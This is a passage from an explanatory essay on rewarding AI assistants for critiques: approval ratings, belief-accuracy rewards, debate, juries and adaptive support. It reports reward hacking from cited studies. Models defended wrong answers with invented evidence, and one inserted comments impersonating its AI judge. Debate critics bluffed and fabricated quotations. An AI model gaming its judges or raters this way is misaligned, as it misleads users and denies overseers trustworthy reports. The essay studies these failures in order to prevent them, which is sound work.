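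| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Ratings of arguments about the passages | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading | General preferences between chatbots | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The reading questions had two possible answers, so raters in the first row ended up less accurate than random guessing. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their programs became harder to read and passed the simple tests raters tended to write, but still failed on harder cases. Raters with more time might have caught more of these problems, but professional critique raters are often short of time too.

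Newer models can exploit AI judges in a similar way. In one part of their experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker model as the only judge. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. In a preliminary test, the problem appeared sooner when the judge was asked to choose between two solutions, as human raters often do.

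Both teams could measure the gap between approval and correctness because their tasks had known answers. Disputed policies have no such answers, so a developer training critiques of them would be able to measure only approval. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgment, contested values and limited attention among the bottlenecks in human supervision. All three apply to someone rating a critique of their own opinion.

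### Rewarding a fall in error

An alternative is to reward the assistant for making people's beliefs more accurate. Let p be the probability that a person gives to a claim before the critique, and p′ the probability they give afterwards. If o is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, the reward is the fall in the person's squared error:

> Reward = (p − o)² − (p′ − o)²

This is the improvement in the person's Brier score on a single claim. If the claim is false, moving someone's probability from 0.7 to 0.4 improves the score by 0.49 − 0.16 = 0.33, and moving it from 0.3 to 0.6 worsens the score by 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27.

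The formula also discourages overselling. Suppose the evidence available to the assistant makes a claim true with probability q. The average reward is then:

> Average reward = (p − q)² − (p′ − q)²

The best result is p′ = q, where the person ends up exactly as confident as the evidence warrants. If q is 0.7, moving an undecided person from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.04 on average, while moving them to complete certainty loses 0.05. A reward for persuasion would be highest at complete certainty, whatever the value of q.

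The mix of true and false claims in training matters here as much as it does for accuracy. Suppose people initially give every claim a probability of 0.5, and an assistant learns to push them all down to 0.2. It gains 0.21 on each false claim and loses 0.39 on each true one. If four in five claims are false, it gains an average of 0.09 per claim. If half are false, it loses an average of 0.09. Training only on debunked myths would therefore reward an assistant for casting doubt on every claim.

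A more serious limit is that calculating the reward requires knowing the right answer. Developers could train on settled claims and hope the assistant's habits carry over to unsettled ones, but nobody can calculate the reward for the claims where people most need help, or for disputes about values. If the developer's answers are wrong, training will teach the assistant to move people towards the developer's mistakes.

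The reward also encourages manipulation when it moves people toward the right answer. Citing an invented trial of 50,000 nurses could lower someone's belief in vitamin C as much as citing the real Cochrane review, and would then receive the same reward. An assistant that learned to invent evidence would mislead people whenever it was wrong about the answer. The formula doesn't measure how well people judge claims a week later, so an assistant could get the full reward by saying "false" and being believed.

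Reinforcement learning needs a great many rewards, and each one requires a person to state a belief twice, so a developer would be tempted to use AI judges instead. Kenton and colleagues tried something similar. They rewarded a critic when it led a fixed AI judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant confirming a solution or refuting it. The critic improved only slowly. It doesn't seem to have lacked knowledge, because the same model learned to classify solutions well when the researchers rewarded it for its own verdicts. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to sway. Human judges can also have these problems.

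### Adding terms for honesty and skill

A developer could address some of these problems by adding terms:

> Reward = fall in squared error + λ × later gain − μ × unsupported statements

The later gain is the improvement in the person's accuracy when they judge new claims without the assistant, and the developer chooses the weights λ and μ. The penalty discourages the assistant from inventing the nurses, if a checker can catch them. But it would not apply to a selective set of true facts.

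The developer has to choose λ, the weight on later gain. Suppose a plain verdict scores 0.33 and does not improve later accuracy, while a guided exercise scores 0.20 and raises later accuracy by five percentage points, or 0.05. The exercise has the higher total only if λ is above 2.6. Experiments can't determine the right weight, because it depends on how much a person's future independence is worth compared with being right today.

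Some researchers have begun to design assistance to build skills that people can use later. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) explicitly aims to improve how people perform without assistance, and looks for situations that are neither too hard for the learner nor already mastered. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) presents a method that follows a person's reasoning as it unfolds and decides when to step in, and assesses those decisions by whether the learning transfers.

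Skill has been harder to improve than immediate accuracy. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), policies trained for accuracy consistently raised it, while policies trained for learning helped only in specific cases. Developers also can't use immediate gains as a measure of learning. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) describes a mathematics study in which the differences between forms of help were clear while people had assistance, but much less clear on the next unaided test. In a diagnostic task, people's later unaided behaviour did differ, but the data could not show whether they had become better at telling cases apart or had only become more or less willing to say yes.

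### Debate as a training method

Debate offers a reward that doesn't require known answers. After each debate, training reinforces whatever the winning side did.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gave early support to this idea. AI models debated about short stories, and the judge, also an AI model, could see only the passages they quoted. After the debaters had trained to win, the judge was four percentage points more accurate. Training a consultant to persuade the judge without an opponent did not produce a similar improvement.

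The researchers also showed the judge speeches from two consultants side by side. Each consultant argued for a different answer without seeing the other's speech. This closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate, so much of the benefit of debate may come from hearing both cases, and less from the rebuttals. But even in this setup, the judge did not become more accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

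Kenton and colleagues trained larger models and tested whether debate prevented the exploitation they had seen with a single model. One copy of the model solved a maths problem, another criticised the solution, and the weaker judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes accepted it, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
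|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

As training continued past the peak, accuracy declined with the judge alone but held up with a critic, and the judge remained reliable for much longer. This matters more than the two-point gain at the peak, because developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked if nobody knows the answers.

Debate worked only after the researchers restrained the critic. Without a word limit, its critiques grew long, and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance but left too little room to explain subtle errors properly. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic bluffed, invented quotations from the solution and wrote in capitals. Letting the solver reply offset much of the damage.

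Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with an easier set of maths questions. Kenton and colleagues say that the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) for the finding that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

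These results are more encouraging for training models to solve problems than for training them to criticise. The solver improved in both experiments, while the critic, whose role is closer to that of an AI devil's advocate, learned to nitpick and bluff. An assistant trained like the critic would serve users badly when they were right. The judges were also AI models, and the subject was mathematics, where a single wrong step can invalidate a solution, whereas arguments about immigration rarely fail so clearly.

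### Juries against judge exploitation

A debater can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes only if those mistakes are predictable. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of debates, but if a judge always favours the longer argument, the debater can learn to make longer arguments. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, identifies such systematic errors as a weak point of debate.

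Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) propose juries as a partial remedy. According to Carro and colleagues, the argument for juries is theoretical. Dishonest debaters can win by exploiting an error that the judges share, so judges with different errors should be harder to exploit. Increasing the size of a jury of identical judges doesn't provide this protection.

Carro and colleagues' results with panels of AI judges fit that prediction. In panels of seven different judges, discussion after the debate raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, which could be due to chance. Expanding panels from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. The copies also tended to conform to the majority. In three-judge panels of copies, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected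 it 18% of the time. In panels of different judges, lone judges changed their answer more often when they were wrong than when they were right.

The mixed panels varied both the underlying model and the demographic profile each judge played, so it isn't clear which kind of difference helped. More importantly, the debaters had not trained against these juries. Judges who cope with ordinary arguments might still share a weakness that debaters would find over thousands of rounds of training.

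### Choosing the form of help by situation

A developer can train an assistant to use more than one style of critique. The assistant could give a verdict to someone who lacks a fact and ask a question when the flaw is already visible in the person's argument. Reinforcement learning can also teach the assistant to make this choice.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, by Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, describes a system that chooses how to help a person make a decision. It chooses a form of help, such as a recommendation, an explanation, help on demand or no help at all, based on the situation. This can include the person's skill, their knowledge of the concept in question, how much they enjoy thinking, and how uncertain the AI is. The reward can be the accuracy of the decision, the person's improvement or their enjoyment. The system learns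 offline, from records of earlier sessions, which avoids trying out bad policies on new people.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2026) tested adaptive support in online experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Harvard's engineering school reports that this support improved the joint performance of people and AI more than any type of support in use today. Harvard is describing its own research, and joint performance is not the same as discernment on contested claims. Still, the sample is large enough to make the general idea worth testing on critiques.

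An assistant that knows nothing about a new user has to learn what helps them as they use it. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* presents Modiste, a tool that tries different forms of support with each person and gradually favours the ones that work for them. This requires feedback on whether each decision was right, which an assistant seldom gets when it discusses contested claims.

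The benefit of matching the style of critique to the user also depends on how often the assistant correctly judges what the user needs. Suppose half of users lack a fact and half have overlooked a flaw. A fact-check raises accuracy by 20 points in the first group and 5 in the second, while a question raises it by 0 in the first and 15 in the second. Fact-checking everyone raises accuracy by 12.5 points on average, and giving each user the better style raises it by 17.5. If the assistant misjudges a third of each group and gives them the less useful style, the average gain falls to 12.5 points, the same as fact-checking everyone.

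Adapting critiques to each person also makes the choice of reward more important. If a system is rewarded for approval or persuasion, it could learn which kind of argument each person finds hardest to resist instead of which critique helps them.

### What developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI have published principles that bear on critique. Anthropic's are in the January 2026 constitution it uses to train its Claude models, and OpenAI's are in the specification described at the start.

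Anthropic tells Claude not to tell even white lies and to match its confidence to the evidence. Claude may influence beliefs through evidence and sound argument, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. This rule forbids some of the manipulation that a reward for accurate user beliefs would reinforce. OpenAI also asks its models to be honest, and tells them not to flatter users or simply agree with them.

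Anthropic wants Claude to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold, in terms that their supporters would recognise and endorse, which is close to the definition of steelmanning. By default, Claude should also keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself, without presenting settled factual questions as open. An assistant following Anthropic's wording would need to argue for a view in terms its supporters accept, while one following OpenAI's rule of proportionate attention would need to estimate how much support the view has.

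Both companies also want users to reach their own conclusions. OpenAI tells its models not to steer people in pursuit of an agenda, and Anthropic wants Claude to encourage independent thinking and avoid fostering reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection. These aims are sensible, but neither document includes a measure of whether users judge claims better.

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure part of this in *HumanAgencyBench*. They used language models to simulate users' requests and to grade how far assistants' replies supported human agency. The six dimensions included encouraging learning, correcting misinformation and avoiding the manipulation of people's values. Support was low to moderate overall, varied widely between developers and dimensions, and did not consistently increase with model capability. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst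 at avoiding value manipulation, so a single agency score would have hidden this weakness.

The benchmark grades the assistant's replies, so a high score for encouraging learning doesn't show that users learned. An assistant could score well by ending every answer with an invitation to practise that real users ignore. Developers have since replaced the models tested. The benchmark is useful as a quick check during training, but it can't replace testing users without the assistant.

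### Challenge that nobody asked for

An assistant that challenges people only on request will mostly reach people who already have doubts. Someone who is certain that vitamin C prevents colds will ask which brand to buy rather than ask for the opposing case. If the assistant only recommends a brand, it helps them act on a false belief and may strengthen it. Users' ratings won't correct this, because people who never learn about the mistake have no reason to complain. This is the best argument for assistants to challenge people without being asked, and it is close to Sarkar's case for the AI provocateur.

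The objection from paternalism is that adults can decide for themselves which of their beliefs to examine. Someone who asks for help with a speech in favour of a car ban has not asked about the ban's drawbacks, and may have heard them many times. Constant challenge also takes time, and the users who found the Socratic search copilot tedious would probably have switched it off if they could. An assistant can't improve people's judgment if it drives them to a more agreeable competitor.

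Mistaken challenges add to the drawbacks of interrupting users. Suppose users mention 100 beliefs, ten of them false, and the assistant challenges 90% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. It will make nine justified challenges and, on average, 4.5 unjustified ones, so a third of its challenges will be wrong. This happens even though the assistant rarely misjudges a true belief, because most of what people say is true.

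Developer bias is the hardest objection to answer. Somebody has to decide which beliefs the assistant should challenge, and a company's blind spots would then reach millions of people at once. Someone who hears odd political views from one friend can at least hear different views from others. Even if every challenge were accurate, the assistant could still be biased in which claims it chose to challenge. For example, it might challenge conservatives about climate but never challenge progressives about nuclear power. Developers could test for this by giving the assistant matched claims from both sides and comparing how often and how forcefully it objects. They could also publish the results, though people would still dispute which claims match.

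These objections to challenging users are weak when a request depends on a false factual premise and the mistake could lose the user money or harm their health. If a user asks which brand of vitamin C to take to prevent colds, the assistant can say "Regular vitamin C doesn't prevent colds in most people, though it may shorten them slightly," which takes a few seconds to read, and still answer the question. The objections are much stronger when the disagreement is about values, because the assistant has no error to correct and the developer's own preferences are most likely to influence the challenge. In those cases, it seems the assistant should do little more than offer to present the other side's best case and let the user accept or decline.

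Even a short correction needs testing. A trial could randomly assign people to an assistant that corrects mistaken premises unasked, one that offers to correct them, or one that does so only on request. Besides accuracy and harmful reversals, the researchers would have to record who turned the feature off or stopped using the assistant, because counting only the people who stayed might make the most irritating version look the most effective.
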